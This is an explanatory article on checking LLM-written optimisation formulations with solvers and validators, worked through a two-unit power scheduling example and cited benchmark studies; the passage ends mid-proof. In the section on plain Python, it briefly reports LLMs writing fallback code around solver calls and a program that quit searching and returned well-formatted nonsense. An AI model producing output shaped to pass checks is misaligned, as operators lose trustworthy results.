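# Checking LLM-written optimisation models and code with solvers and validators: how the loops work and how far they can be trusted

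## What a verification loop is, with a small example

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to find the best decision among those the rules of a situation allow, such as which power plants to run, how to route a fleet of trucks, or how many nurses to put on a shift. Engineers have had dependable programs for the calculation, called solvers, for decades. Modelling, which means stating the problem in a form that a solver accepts, is harder. In *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, Udell (2026) describes solvers as extremely reliable but says that modelling takes expertise, and reports that 81% of the commercial users of Gurobi, a widely used solver, have advanced degrees.

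Since about 2022, researchers have tried to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write optimisation models. An LLM can turn a plain-language description of a problem into mathematics and code, but it makes mistakes. Many systems therefore use a verification loop, in which the LLM writes a draft, a solver or a rule-based program checks it, and the LLM repairs what failed. The checks and repairs repeat until the draft passes or the system reaches a set number of attempts.

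### Formulations, solvers and validators

A formulation is the mathematical statement of a decision problem. It consists of variables (the quantities to decide), constraints (the conditions the decision must satisfy), an objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise) and data (the fixed numbers, such as prices and capacities).

As a small example, an operator has two generating units and one hour to plan. Unit A produces 50 to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and unit B produces 20 to 60 MW at $40. Either unit can also be off. Demand is 90 MW. The running units must together keep 30 MW of spare capacity, called spinning reserve, in case a unit fails or demand rises. Grid engineers call the full-size problem, with many units and hours, unit commitment.

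Let p_A and p_B stand for the two outputs in MW, and let u_A and u_B be switches, 1 for on and 0 for off. The formulation is then:

```
minimise     20·p_A + 40·p_B                          cost in $
subject to   p_A + p_B = 90                           demand
             50·u_A ≤ p_A ≤ 100·u_A                   limits of unit A
             20·u_B ≤ p_B ≤ 60·u_B                    limits of unit B
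             (100·u_A − p_A) + (60·u_B − p_B) ≥ 30    spinning reserve
             u_A, u_B ∈ {0, 1}
```

When u_A is 0, both limits of unit A become 0, so the unit produces nothing and adds nothing to the reserve. When u_A is 1, the unit's real limits of 50 and 100 MW apply. There are only four ways to set the switches, so the problem can be solved by hand.

| Units on | Cheapest way to meet 90 MW | Spare capacity | Result |
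|---|---|---|---|
| None | impossible | 0 MW | fails demand |
| B only | impossible, B stops at 60 MW | – | fails demand |
| A only | A at 90 MW, $1,800 | 10 MW | fails reserve |
| A and B | A at 70 MW, B at 20 MW, $2,200 | 70 MW | correct answer |

When both units are on, B runs at its minimum of 20 MW because each megawatt-hour from B costs twice as much as one from A.

A formulation is a linear program if every expression in it is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers and the variables may take fractional values. In the example, a unit must be either on or off, so some of the variables have to be whole numbers, which makes the formulation a mixed-integer linear program. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2023), an early paper on LLM-written formulations, gives the general form: minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, with some entries of x restricted to integers. Here x is the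 list of variables, c is the list of their costs, and each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, is one constraint. In the example, x is (p_A, p_B, u_A, u_B) and c is (20, 40, 0, 0). The reserve constraint is the row (1, 1, −100, −60) with −30 on the right-hand side.

A solver is a program that searches for the best values of the variables. Most solvers for mixed-integer programs use a method called branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the easier linear program that remains. In the example, the solution to that program has unit B one third on and costs about $1,933, and no real schedule can cost less than that. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with B off (u_B = 0) and one with B on (u_B = 1). No schedule meets the reserve with B off, and the cheapest schedule with B on costs $2,200. No other branch is left,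 so the solver has proved that $2,200 is the minimum. It returns the schedule with a status, which in this case is optimal. The other possible statuses are infeasible (no assignment satisfies all the constraints), unbounded and stopped early.

A validator applies fixed rules to a draft or a solution and accepts or rejects it, without searching for solutions itself. The validator built for *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) first rejects answers with unknown names or negative quantities. It then tests every constraint and writes a readable message for each violation. Finally, it recalculates the objective from the raw decisions instead of using any total the LLM reported.

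### Why the LLM writes the formulation and not the schedule

An LLM could also skip the mathematics and reply with the schedule itself. Tso and colleagues tested this approach by giving six models 200 fully specified problems from ten fields, with no solver to call. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of the tasks, and in 30.5% it also came within 0.1% of the true optimum. Among answers that satisfied the constraints, the models averaged 89 to 96% on a score for closeness to the optimal objective value, so the main difficulty was meeting all the constraints at once. In crew assignment, where rules on coverage, workload and qualifications interact, the models satisfied all the constraints in an average of 0.8% of tasks.

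Larger problems make this worse. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview for the point nearest to a given target, subject to one equality, one inequality and no negative values. The model gave a valid answer in 93.3% of cases with 30 variables but in 13.3% with 60, even though it had up to five attempts with feedback. Many of the invalid answers narrowly missed the equality. In a related task, dividing a power budget among radio channels, the model often found the right pattern of allocation but slightly exceeded the budget. A grid schedule contains the same kind of equality for every hour, because supply has to match demand.

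Part of the trouble is arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding two random numbers of up to 100 digits, and they still made errors, mostly in carrying or lining up the digits. This evidence will become dated as models improve. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that LLMs now help to prove open research problems, and that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often call a tool for larger calculations. But there is a stronger reason to ask for a formulation, however well a model calculates. A schedule that an LLM produces by its own reasoning comes with no proof that it is the cheapest possible. A formulation can go to a solver that supplies the proof, and an engineer can read it line by line.

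*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working on the same problems: reasoning in text only, reasoning with Python for the calculations but no solver, and writing code for a solver. Each percentage is the share of hard instances on which DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.1% of the optimal value.

| Problem | Text only | Python, no solver | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip through a set of cities | 2.0% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
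| Choosing items for a knapsack | 45.6% | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| Cheapest flow through a network | 0.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

Python removed many of the arithmetic errors, but the model still missed conditions that apply to the problem as a whole. The solver eliminated most of the remaining errors, and a further experiment indicates where the rest come from. When Chen and colleagues reworded the problems or added a constant to the objective, accuracy hardly changed. When they added one or two simple constraints, such as a rule that the tour must use exactly one of two named roads, accuracy fell clearly even with the solver. The model had left constraints out of the formulation or stated them wrongly, and the solver then solved that faulty formulation.

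### Once round the loop

Suppose an LLM drafts the two-unit problem correctly except that it leaves out the reserve constraint.

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) describes a loop built for this kind of problem. The LLM first fills in a typed list of parameters (units, hours, capacities, costs, demand, reserves), each with a stated size. It then uses the list to write the variables, constraints and objective, followed by the code for Gurobi.

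The next checks run before solving, because they take little computation and can identify the exact fault. Hu and colleagues' validator checks types, ranges, array sizes and simple consistency, such as whether the minimum output is no larger than the maximum. A draft that swapped unit A's limits of 50 and 100 MW would fail at this stage. A validator can also compare the reserve required in the description with the constraints in the draft, and Hu and colleagues list missing reserve coupling among the omissions their system looks for. In this example, we assume the validator checks only the data, so the draft passes.

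The solver then runs. It returns the status "optimal", with unit A at 90 MW, unit B off and a cost of $1,800.

After the solve, a validator checks this schedule against the operator's requirements. Output equals demand, Unit A is within its limits, and 90 MWh at $20 comes to $1,800. But the spare capacity is only 100 − 90 = 10 MW, and the operator asked for 30 MW. The validator rejects the schedule, and the system returns the draft to the LLM with a message that the reserve is 10 MW and the requirement is 30 MW. The LLM adds the missing reserve constraint. The second solve gives 70 MW from A and 20 MW from B for $2,200. The validator finds 70 MW of spare capacity and accepts the schedule, which ends the loop.

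Other systems use the same steps but give the LLM a smaller job. In *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026), the LLM only proposes a few on/off decisions to fix in advance, and the solver determines the rest. An optional check before the solve tests whether the units that remain free can meet demand in every hour. Another optional check, after the solve, holds the on/off decisions fixed and runs a quick dispatch or power-flow calculation to confirm that the solution meets the reserve requirement and line limits. If a check finds a violation, the LLM makes a new proposal.

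The loop also needs a rule for when to stop, because an LLM may fail to find the fault or may break something that was right (a regression). Hu and colleagues stop after five rounds. In the experiments of AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, one or two extra rounds of debugging raised the success rate considerably, but later rounds added almost nothing because a model that had not succeeded by then was usually stuck on a wrong approach. If the loop runs out of attempts, it should report a failure rather than give the operator its last draft as an answer.

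The reserve check in the example worked because somebody had put the 30 MW requirement into the validator separately from the draft. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) includes this separation in its definition of a verification loop, which has four stages: execute, observe, compare with the original intent, and correct. The observation has to come through a different code path from the one that produced the result, since a process cannot detect many of the defects it creates. A validator that took its rules from the LLM's draft would have tested demand and unit limits, found nothing wrong and accepted the $1,800 schedule. That would be a false acceptance, where a check passes a wrong output.

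Independence is harder to achieve when the LLM also writes the checks. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues had the LLM generate tests from the problem description. These tests raised the success rate with GPT-4 but lowered it with the weaker GPT-3.5, because many of that model's tests were wrong and misdirected the repairs.

### Three questions about a draft

The draft without the reserve shows the difference between three easily confused questions: whether the draft runs, whether it has a solution, and whether it states the right problem.

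A draft with a misspelt variable name does not run, and the programming language reports the error at once. A draft that sets the reserve at 80 MW instead of 30 runs, but the solver returns "infeasible" because the two units can make only 160 MW together and demand takes 90, which leaves 70 for the reserve. The draft with no reserve constraint runs and has a solution, but it states the wrong problem.

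The solver correctly proved that $1,800 is the minimum cost for the constraints it received in that last draft. But the matrix A has one row too few, and nothing in the file marks where the missing row should be. The mistake can't be detected from a higher cost either, because removing a constraint can never raise the minimum. Every schedule that satisfies the longer list of constraints also satisfies the shorter one. The faulty draft is $400 cheaper than the correct one, so anyone who compared the two on cost would choose the faulty one.

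A formulation is faithful if its constraints and objective match what the problem description requires. A formulation that runs and returns a solution but is not faithful is a silent failure. An infeasible status does not prove that a formulation is unfaithful. If demand were 150 MW, a faithful formulation would be infeasible, because 150 MW of output and 30 MW of reserve exceed the 160 MW available.

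The share of drafts that a solver can solve can be much higher than the share that are correct. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), cites a test on retail planning problems with many interacting constraints. The solver could solve 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's drafts, but only 0.5% were correct formulations. This is an extreme case, and the problems were chosen for their difficulty.

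The distinction also matters for reading published results. Hu and colleagues report success on all their test scenarios and measure solution quality by the optimality gap, the distance between the best solution found and the solver's proven bound. The draft without a reserve would score a perfect gap of zero. They guarded against this by separately checking every schedule against the constraints of the original problem. They could do this because they had generated the problems themselves and so had the correct constraints, which an operator who starts from a page of text does not have.

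### Early systems, 2022 to 2024

This line of work took shape with NL4Opt, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes its 1,101 short word problems, all linear programs. Entrants first labelled the parts of each text (variables, limits, objective) and then generated the formulation. The winning team scored 0.899 on a measure that counts the objective and constraints one by one, so a formulation with one constraint missing still earned most of the credit. After the contest, the organisers tested ChatGPT without training it on the task, and it scored 0.927. They listed missing constraints among its common errors.

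NL4Opt covered only the formulation. The first OptiMUS paper, in October 2023, added the solver, tests and repairs, and solved nearly twice as many of its 52 textbook problems as a basic prompt did. In a second *OptiMUS* paper, AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell (2024) divided the work among LLM agents that formulate, program and evaluate under a manager, and kept the numerical data in a separate file so that large problems fit into short prompts. Around the same time, Chain-of-Experts used a team of specialised agents, while ORLM and LLMOPT trained smaller models for the task. The original test problems soon became easy. Udell lists OpenAI's o1 at above 95% on NL4Opt with only a direct prompt, and at 44% on IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry.

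## Drafting a formulation that can be checked

When an LLM writes solver code directly from a problem description, the code mixes numbers, constraints and solver calls, so a validator can check little before the code runs. Many systems therefore have the LLM write the formulation in a more restricted form, so that simple programs can find some of the errors before the solver starts.

### Typed schemas

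A typed schema is a form with named fields that each accept only one kind of value. A schema for the two-unit example could look like this, with the values from a correct draft in the last column.

| Field | Size | Unit | Allowed values | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| units | any | – | unique names | A, B |
| hours | one number | h | whole number, at least 1 | 1 |
| p_min | one per unit | MW | 0 to 1,000 | 50, 20 |
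| p_max | one per unit | MW | 0 to 1,000 | 100, 60 |
| cost | one per unit | $/MWh | 1 to 500 | 20, 40 |
| demand | one per hour | MW | 0 to 1,000 | 90 |
| reserve | one per hour | MW | 0 to 1,000 | 30 |

This schema covers only the data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IR2Solve*, put the whole formulation into one. Their LLM writes a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with sections for sets, parameters, variables, the objective and the constraints. The mathematics goes into short strings that may contain arithmetic, declared names and sums, but no other program code. In this format, the reserve constraint of the example would be:

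```
{ "name":     "reserve",
  "expr_lhs": "quicksum(p_max[i]*u[i] - p[i] for i in units)",
  "sense":    ">=",
  "expr_rhs": "reserve" }
```

The LLM's work ends with this file. An ordinary program tidies the names and indices and corrects a few unambiguous errors. A compiler then turns each entry into one Gurobi constraint. The same file always produces the same model, so an engineer who has read the file knows what the solver will receive.

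Each entry has to state a single concrete relation, so the rule that every unit stays below its maximum becomes two entries, one for A and one for B. Without this requirement, LLMs often write something like `p[i] <= p_max[i]*u[i]` and don't say which units i stands for. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on 153 problems, the requirement reduced such errors from 522 to 39. However, it makes formulations longer. A week of hourly scheduling for 100 units would need 33,600 entries for the output limits alone.

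The same tests show how much each step contributed. The LLM was GPT-4o throughout.

| Method | Gurobi model builds | Correct optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi code written directly | 37.3% | 7.2% |
| JSON formulation | 44.4% | 35.9% |
| The same, with one relation per entry | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| The same, with automatic corrections | 79.1% | 68.6% |

The 7.2% makes the schema look better than it is, because Zhu and colleagues did not tune the prompt for direct code. CAFA, a published method that also generates code directly, is a fairer comparison. It scored 41.1% and 44.5% on the two problem sets, against 64.3% and 70.3% for the full schema method. However, the CAFA figures come from a survey with somewhat different settings. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer coding mistakes.

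Most of the remaining failures were visible. With the full method, 20.9% of the drafts did not build and 3.9% built but gave no solution, while 6.6% solved with a wrong optimal value. About one in eleven of the drafts that solved was therefore a silent failure.

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) reverses this order: the LLM writes solver code first and produces the JSON formulation only after a successful solve. Xie chose this order because the LLM gave unstable results when it had to write the JSON from the problem description and table layouts alone. The two findings are compatible because Xie's format requires more. It stores expressions as trees and refers to outside data files, whereas Zhu and colleagues used short benchmark problems with all the numbers in the text.

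### Checks before the solve

Once the data sit in a schema, the checks are simple rules. Each of these drafts of the example contains one error.

| Draft | Rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| p_min = 50, 200 | minimum no larger than maximum | unit B: 200 is above 60 |
| cost = 20 | one cost per unit | one value for two units |
| demand = 90,000 kW | demand is in MW | wrong unit |
| demand = 90,000 MW | demand is at most 1,000 | out of range |

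The last two rows show why a schema needs ranges as well as units. A unit check only compares labels. If the LLM converts the number to kilowatts but leaves the label at MW, the labels still agree and only the range check can catch the mistake. The range also has to suit the system, because this draft would pass with a limit of 100,000 MW, which might be reasonable for a large national grid.

With a schema, a program can also check for unused fields before solving. In the first section's draft that left out the reserve constraint, the reserve field would contain 30, but no constraint would refer to it. The check works only if the schema has a reserve field, and it does not test whether a constraint uses the field correctly, so a reserve constraint with the inequality reversed would pass.

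Some errors in the data get past all of these rules. Suppose the LLM swaps the two costs and enters 40 for A and 20 for B. There are still two values, each with the right type, unit and range. The solver treats B as cheaper and returns 50 MW from A and 40 MW from B, at a reported cost of $2,800. The schedule meets demand, respects the limits and leaves 70 MW of spare capacity, so it also passes a check of the operator's requirements after the solve. At the real prices it costs $2,600, which is $400 more than the best schedule.

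*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes a repair system that separates these two kinds of error. A program checks the schema, data shapes, keys and units, and whether the Gurobi model builds. It can check a requirement only when the requirement refers to a specific typed item in the model. A separate LLM audit checks whether the model matches the problem description. The program verifies that the audit's quotations appear word for word in the description, which rules out invented quotations, but the audit still relies on the LLM to link the $20 to unit A.

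### Keeping the data apart from the model

The formulation in the first section contains the number 100 twice, in the output limit of unit A and in the reserve constraint. If maintenance lowers the unit's maximum to 90 MW and somebody changes only the output limit, the model counts 10 MW of spare capacity that does not exist. Using the name p_max in both places avoids this. *ORGEval* (2025) notes that keeping the model and its data in separate files is standard practice in modelling languages such as AMPL and Pyomo.

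Keeping the data separate also makes a model easier to test, because a tester can change one value and see whether the answer responds as it should. For example, raising the reserve to 80 MW should make the example infeasible. In *ORThought*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have the LLM write the model as a function with parameters. The function returns the optimal value, or "None" if the model is infeasible or unbounded. That is convenient for automatic testing, but a repair loop also needs the solver status, since infeasible and unbounded models have different faults.

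Xie keeps the data out of the prompt. The LLM tells the user which tables to supply and writes code that reads them. One of Xie's tests, a supply-chain problem, had 361,092 demand figures and 9.7 million variables, far too much to paste into a prompt. If only the data change later, a program rebuilds the model from the saved JSON file and the new tables without calling an LLM. This avoids the cost of another LLM call, and an engineer who has approved the formulation does not have to check a new draft each time demand changes.

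It is less clear whether separation helps the LLM get the formulation right. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*, presented the same problems with the numbers either in the text or in separate tables. The LLMs tended to write numbers from the text directly into the constraints, but when the numbers were in tables they declared named parameters, as a good modeller would. With tables, however, the share of drafts that compiled fell from 51% to 45%, and the share with the exact optimal value fell from 23% to 22%.

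The effect also varied between models. GPT-4o mini's score for closeness to the correct optimal value fell from 0.82 to 0.40 on one set of textbook problems, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.74 to 0.85 on a harder set. Common faults were constraints that used undeclared names and data files that gave values to parameters missing from the model. A compiler reports both, so separation mostly adds errors that are easy to detect.

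Accuracy dropped much further when the LLM first had to calculate a parameter that the tables did not contain, such as profit from revenue and expenses. Only 8% of these drafts gave the exact optimal value. Xie handles such calculations in a separate step before modelling, in which the LLM writes and runs a script, for example to turn map coordinates into distances. Another aid is a short summary of each file, such as the list of column names, data types and a few sample values that a program gave the LLM in the tests for *MiniOpt* (2026).

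### Templates and free drafting

A template is a formulation that an expert writes in advance, with gaps for the data. A unit-commitment template, such as the one in Hu and colleagues' system, already contains the reserve constraint, so the LLM only has to fill in the 30 MW and cannot leave the constraint out.

A template has no gap for a rule that its author did not foresee, such as an operator's rule that unit B may run only when unit A is running. A system that only fills gaps leaves the rule out, and the formulation still passes every schema check because the schema has no field for the rule either. An LLM that drafts freely can add the constraint u_B ≤ u_A, but it can also leave out the reserve.

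Some systems combine the two approaches by using templates for individual rules. In *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026), the LLM matches each rule in the description to one or more templates from a library, or relies on its own knowledge. Each template offers several mathematical versions of the same rule. *COMPASS* (2026) retrieves several complementary templates because real problems seldom follow one standard pattern. It also learns which templates to choose, partly from whether a solver could solve earlier drafts. This helps it avoid broken drafts, but a draft with a missing constraint can also be solved.

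The literature seems to have no direct comparison of templates and free drafting with the same LLM and problems. For a safety-relevant system, a reasonable compromise is to use reviewed templates for the standard rules and mark every freely written constraint for an engineer to read.

### Plain Python, OR-Tools or MiniZinc

The language the LLM writes in also affects how many drafts work and how many are silently wrong. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, May 2026) studied this with CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling, packing and routing. Any valid solution is enough for 58 of them, and the other 42 require the best one. Each problem comes with many sets of data, called instances, for a total of 4,577. The results cover the 2,565 instances that the reference solver could settle within 256 seconds.

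Three LLMs (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) tackled every problem in three ways:

- **Plain Python:** the LLM writes the whole search algorithm and may not use a solver.
- **Python with OR-Tools:** the LLM states the variables and constraints in Python and passes them to CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools.
- **MiniZinc with OR-Tools:** the LLM states them in MiniZinc, a language designed for constraint problems, and CP-SAT again does the search.

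CP-SAT does the solving in both OR-Tools versions, so a difference between them comes mainly from how the LLM writes the formulation.

Every program first had to run on a small instance and then finish a harder one within 30 seconds. If it failed, the LLM had up to four rounds to repair it. These tests did not check whether the answers were correct, which Wang and colleagues did afterwards by inserting each answer into a reference model. Each cell gives the share of all instances with a correct answer, followed by the fidelity, which is the share of returned answers that were correct.

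| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 29.1% / 60.9% | 63.4% / 81.2% | 60.6% / 85.6% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 43.9% / 83.9% | 70.2% / 89.3% | 71.6% / 87.8% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30.0% / 88.8% | 52.2% / 92.4% | 54.4% / 92.5% |

Python with OR-Tools solved the most instances with every LLM, but MiniZinc was right most often when it gave an answer. With GPT-5.3-Codex, out of 100 instances, OR-Tools in Python answered about 70 correctly and 8 wrongly, and gave no answer for 21. MiniZinc answered 52 correctly and 4 wrongly, and gave no answer for 44. If an engineer can step in when the program returns nothing, MiniZinc's fewer wrong answers may make up for the additional instances it leaves unsolved.

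Wang and colleagues attribute MiniZinc's lower coverage to the LLMs being less fluent in it than in Python. Its higher fidelity is consistent with MiniZinc checking types and structure before it solves, which removes some faulty drafts. However, the fidelity figures cover different instances for each language. MiniZinc programs answered fewer instances, which may have been easier, and this could explain part of the advantage.

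Plain Python had the lowest fidelity because the LLM could get the search wrong as well as the constraints. Some programs returned nonsense when the search took too long. For a puzzle about packing squares, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that stopped searching after a fixed number of steps and placed every square in the same corner. The output had the right format, so a schema check would have accepted it. Solver-based programs can have the same fault. Wang and colleagues had to forbid fallbacks because the LLMs otherwise wrapped the solver call in code that passed difficult instances to a homemade Python search.

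### Where the wrong answers came from

Wang and colleagues also traced the causes of wrong answers from Python with OR-Tools. Of the 837 wrong answers that broke the reference model's constraints, they audited 750, which came from twelve problems. In all 750, the LLM had mistranslated the problem description, and the solver had worked correctly on the model it was given.

| Cause | Share | Example |
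|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | 38% | The LLM states most of a long list of rules and omits one or two |
| Output-format mismatch | 36% | In a kidney-exchange problem, the LLMs mark an unmatched pair by linking it to itself, which the reference model rejects |
| Wrong problem recalled | 16% | The LLM makes a travelling purchaser visit every city, as in the better-known salesman problem, although the purchaser may skip some |
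| Misread marker value | 10% | The LLM reads a fuel cost of 0 as "no road", but it means a free move |

The percentages are approximate because the audit generally assigned one main cause to a whole problem. The kidney-exchange problem alone accounts for 108 of the format mismatches.

Format mismatches and misread markers together make up almost half of the audited cases. A good schema could prevent many of them, for example by specifying that 0 means a free move and how to record an unmatched pair. Some of these mistakes arguably stem from the benchmark's descriptions, which didn't specify such conventions. Dropped constraints are harder to prevent, and they produce no error message for the repair loop to use.

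All three LLMs gave wrong answers to five of the twelve problems. A second LLM is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it may misread the same sentence in the same way.

### Asking the LLM for a faster search

A correct formulation can still be too slow to use. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) gives an example in which Gurobi took about 236 times as long to solve an LLM's model as an expert's. To test whether asking the LLM for a faster model helps, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with a prompt that also asked for efficiency, through tighter bounds, extra constraints or guidance for the search.

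The median speed-up was only 1.03 to 1.12 times. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct answers rose or fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. With Python and OR-Tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and its fidelity fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

These averages hide large changes on individual problems. In a bus-driver problem, the original MiniZinc model minimised the number of shifts. In the version meant to be faster, GPT-5.3-Codex fixed that number at a lower bound given in the data and removed the objective. Most instances need more shifts than that, so accuracy fell from 75% to 8.3%. In a path-drawing puzzle, the LLM expanded a 40-line model to 156 lines by adding constraints meant to help. The new model was too big for CP-SAT to load in time on most instances, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Repair rounds tended to keep such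 additions.

Some shortcuts did work. For a knight's tour on a chessboard, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a routine that found a valid tour and passed it to the solver, which raised accuracy from 6.7% to 56.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex also tended to use the solver's built-in features instead of inventing its own methods, which Wang and colleagues consider an important reason why the efficiency prompt harmed it less. They recommend using the LLM mainly to state the variables, constraints and objective, and checking any search shortcut separately before use.

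A guess is safer given to the solver as a hint, which it may ignore, than as a fixed value. In the two-unit example, an LLM might notice that unit A is cheaper and can meet the 90 MW alone, and so fix u_B at 0 to save time. The reserve constraint would then make the model infeasible, because A alone leaves only 10 MW spare. If the LLM gives u_B = 0 as a hint instead, the solver can discard it and still find the $2,200 schedule.

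## What a solver's verdict proves

A draft that passes the schema checks goes to the solver, which returns a status. The status applies only to the formulation as written, including any mistakes, and some statuses prove less about it than their names suggest.

### What each status establishes

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists 17 statuses. These matter most to a verification loop:

| Status | What it establishes about the formulation |
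|---|---|
| Optimal | The returned solution satisfies every constraint and no other solution is better, both within small tolerances |
| Infeasible | No assignment satisfies all the constraints together |
| Unbounded | There is a direction in which the objective improves without limit |
| Infeasible or unbounded | One of the two holds, but the solver has not determined which |
| Time limit, with a solution | The best possible value lies between the value found and a proven bound |
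| Time limit, no solution | A solution may or may not exist |
| Numerical trouble | Nothing, because the solver gave up |

An optimal status combines two findings. In the two-unit example, the schedule with A at 70 MW and B at 20 MW shows that $2,200 is achievable, and the solver's bound shows that no schedule costs less. The bound can be wrong even when the schedule is right, so the two need separate checks.

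An unbounded status does not show that a model has a feasible solution, as Gurobi points out. Suppose the operator can also sell surplus power at $30 per megawatt-hour, and the draft leaves out both unit A's upper limit and the reserve. Each extra megawatt-hour from A costs $20 and earns $30, so the total cost falls by $10 each time, without limit. If the draft also required B to run and gave it a minimum of 200 MW and a maximum of 60 MW, no schedule would satisfy it, but each extra megawatt-hour from A would still lower the cost by $10. Gurobi recommends setting the objective to zero and solving again to check whether a feasible solution exists. In power scheduling, an unbounded status usually means a missing limit or a wrong sign, because real plants have finite capacity.

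A loop must also distinguish "no solution found yet" from "infeasible". If the solver runs out of time and the system reports to the LLM that the constraints conflict, the LLM may loosen a constraint that was correct.

### The optimality gap

During branch and bound, the solver keeps the best solution found so far, with value z_P, and a bound z_D that no solution can beat. Gurobi defines the optimality gap (*MIPGap*) as |z_P − z_D| / |z_P|.

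In the two-unit example, the first bound was about $1,933. If the solver had already found the $2,200 schedule and stopped there, the gap would be (2,200 − 1,933) / 2,200, or 12.1%. That schedule is the best one, but the solver would not have proved it.

By default, Gurobi reports "optimal" once the gap falls below 0.01%. On a grid that costs $10 million a day to run, an "optimal" schedule could therefore cost up to $1,000 a day more than the true minimum.

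On large problems, solvers often stop without proving that their solution is optimal. *FrontierOR* (2026) is a benchmark of 180 tasks from operations-research papers, with 900 large instances. Gurobi had one hour and one processor core for each instance. In 471 cases it found a feasible solution but did not prove it optimal, and the median gap in those cases was 24.3%. If the objective is to minimise cost, a gap of that size means the true minimum could be as low as about three quarters of the cost found.

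A small gap is no evidence that a formulation is faithful, because the solver computes both numbers in the gap from that same formulation. The draft without a reserve constraint has a gap of zero, while the correct draft has a gap of 12.1% when the solver is stopped early, so a system that picked the draft with the smaller gap would pick the wrong one.

### Certificates for linear programs

A certificate is data that lets a simple, separate program confirm a solver's verdict. If the verdict is that a solution is feasible, the solution itself is the certificate. The checker substitutes 70 and 20 into each constraint and confirms that it holds. This takes one pass through the constraints, even if the problem took hours to solve.

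An infeasible verdict comes with no solution to substitute. Suppose the LLM mistypes the demand as 900 MW, which passes the schema's limit of 1,000. The two units can produce only 160 MW, so the solver returns "infeasible". To prove this, multiply some of the constraints by suitable weights and add them up:

```
constraint                                  weight
p_A − 100·u_A ≤ 0        limit of unit A        1
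p_B −  60·u_B ≤ 0        limit of unit B        1
u_A ≤ 1                  switch A             100
u_B ≤ 1                  switch B              60
−p_A − p_B ≤ −900        demand                 1
-------------------------------------------------
0 ≤ −740                 sum
```

The first four rows add up to p_A + p_B ≤ 160. Adding the demand row cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −740. Any schedule that satisfied all five constraints would also have to satisfy this inequality, which is false, so no such schedule exists.

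Farkas' lemma guarantees that a proof of this kind exists for every infeasible linear program. If no x satisfies Ax ≤ b, there are nonnegative weights y such that yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. An equality such as the demand constraint counts as two inequalities, one in each direction. The weights are the certificate, and a checker can confirm it using only multiplication and addition.

The weights also identify constraints that clash, which an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) can narrow to a minimal set. But the operator can't tell from the weights which number is wrong. The demand might really be 900 MW, with several units missing from the draft.

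According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, the solver provides Farkas certificates only for linear programs, and only if the user turns on the InfUnbdInfo setting. A system can still get a certificate for the 900 MW draft by dropping the requirement that the switches be whole numbers, solving the resulting linear program and reading off the weights. This works because the proof above doesn't depend on that requirement.

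### Why integer problems need longer proofs

Suppose instead that demand falls to 15 MW on a quiet night. Unit A can't run below 50 MW or unit B below 20, so the formulation is infeasible. But no weighted sum of its constraints can prove it, because the linear program without the whole-number requirement has a solution. In that solution B is three quarters on and produces 15 MW, with exactly 30 MW to spare. The proof has to treat the two positions of B's switch separately:

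- **B off:** A has to produce all 15 MW. A's minimum output then allows its switch to be at most 0.3, but the reserve needs it to be at least 0.45.
- **B on:** B produces at least 20 MW, which is more than the demand.

Each case has its own weighted sum, and together the cases cover every possibility. At worst, the number of cases doubles with each extra switch, and a schedule for 100 units over 24 hours has 2,400 switches. Solvers rule out most combinations in large groups, but the proofs can still be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) deals with a combinatorics problem for which a single sequential certificate would exceed 1 terabyte, by an earlier estimate. The paper split the problem into 38 parts, each with its own certificate, and a checker confirmed all of them in 1,970 seconds of processor time. The certificates do not cover the splitting.

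Rounding can sometimes replace a split into cases. This is a complete proof that no schedule in the original example, with demand at 90 MW, costs less than $2,200:

```
1.  100·u_A + 60·u_B ≥ 120      reserve plus demand
2.  60·u_B ≥ 20                 line 1, using u_A ≤ 1
3.  u_B ≥ 1/3                   line 2 divided by 60
4.  u_B ≥ 1                     rounded up, u_B is a whole number
5.  p_B ≥ 20                    line 4 and B's minimum output
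6.  cost = 20·(p_A + p_B) + 20·p_B
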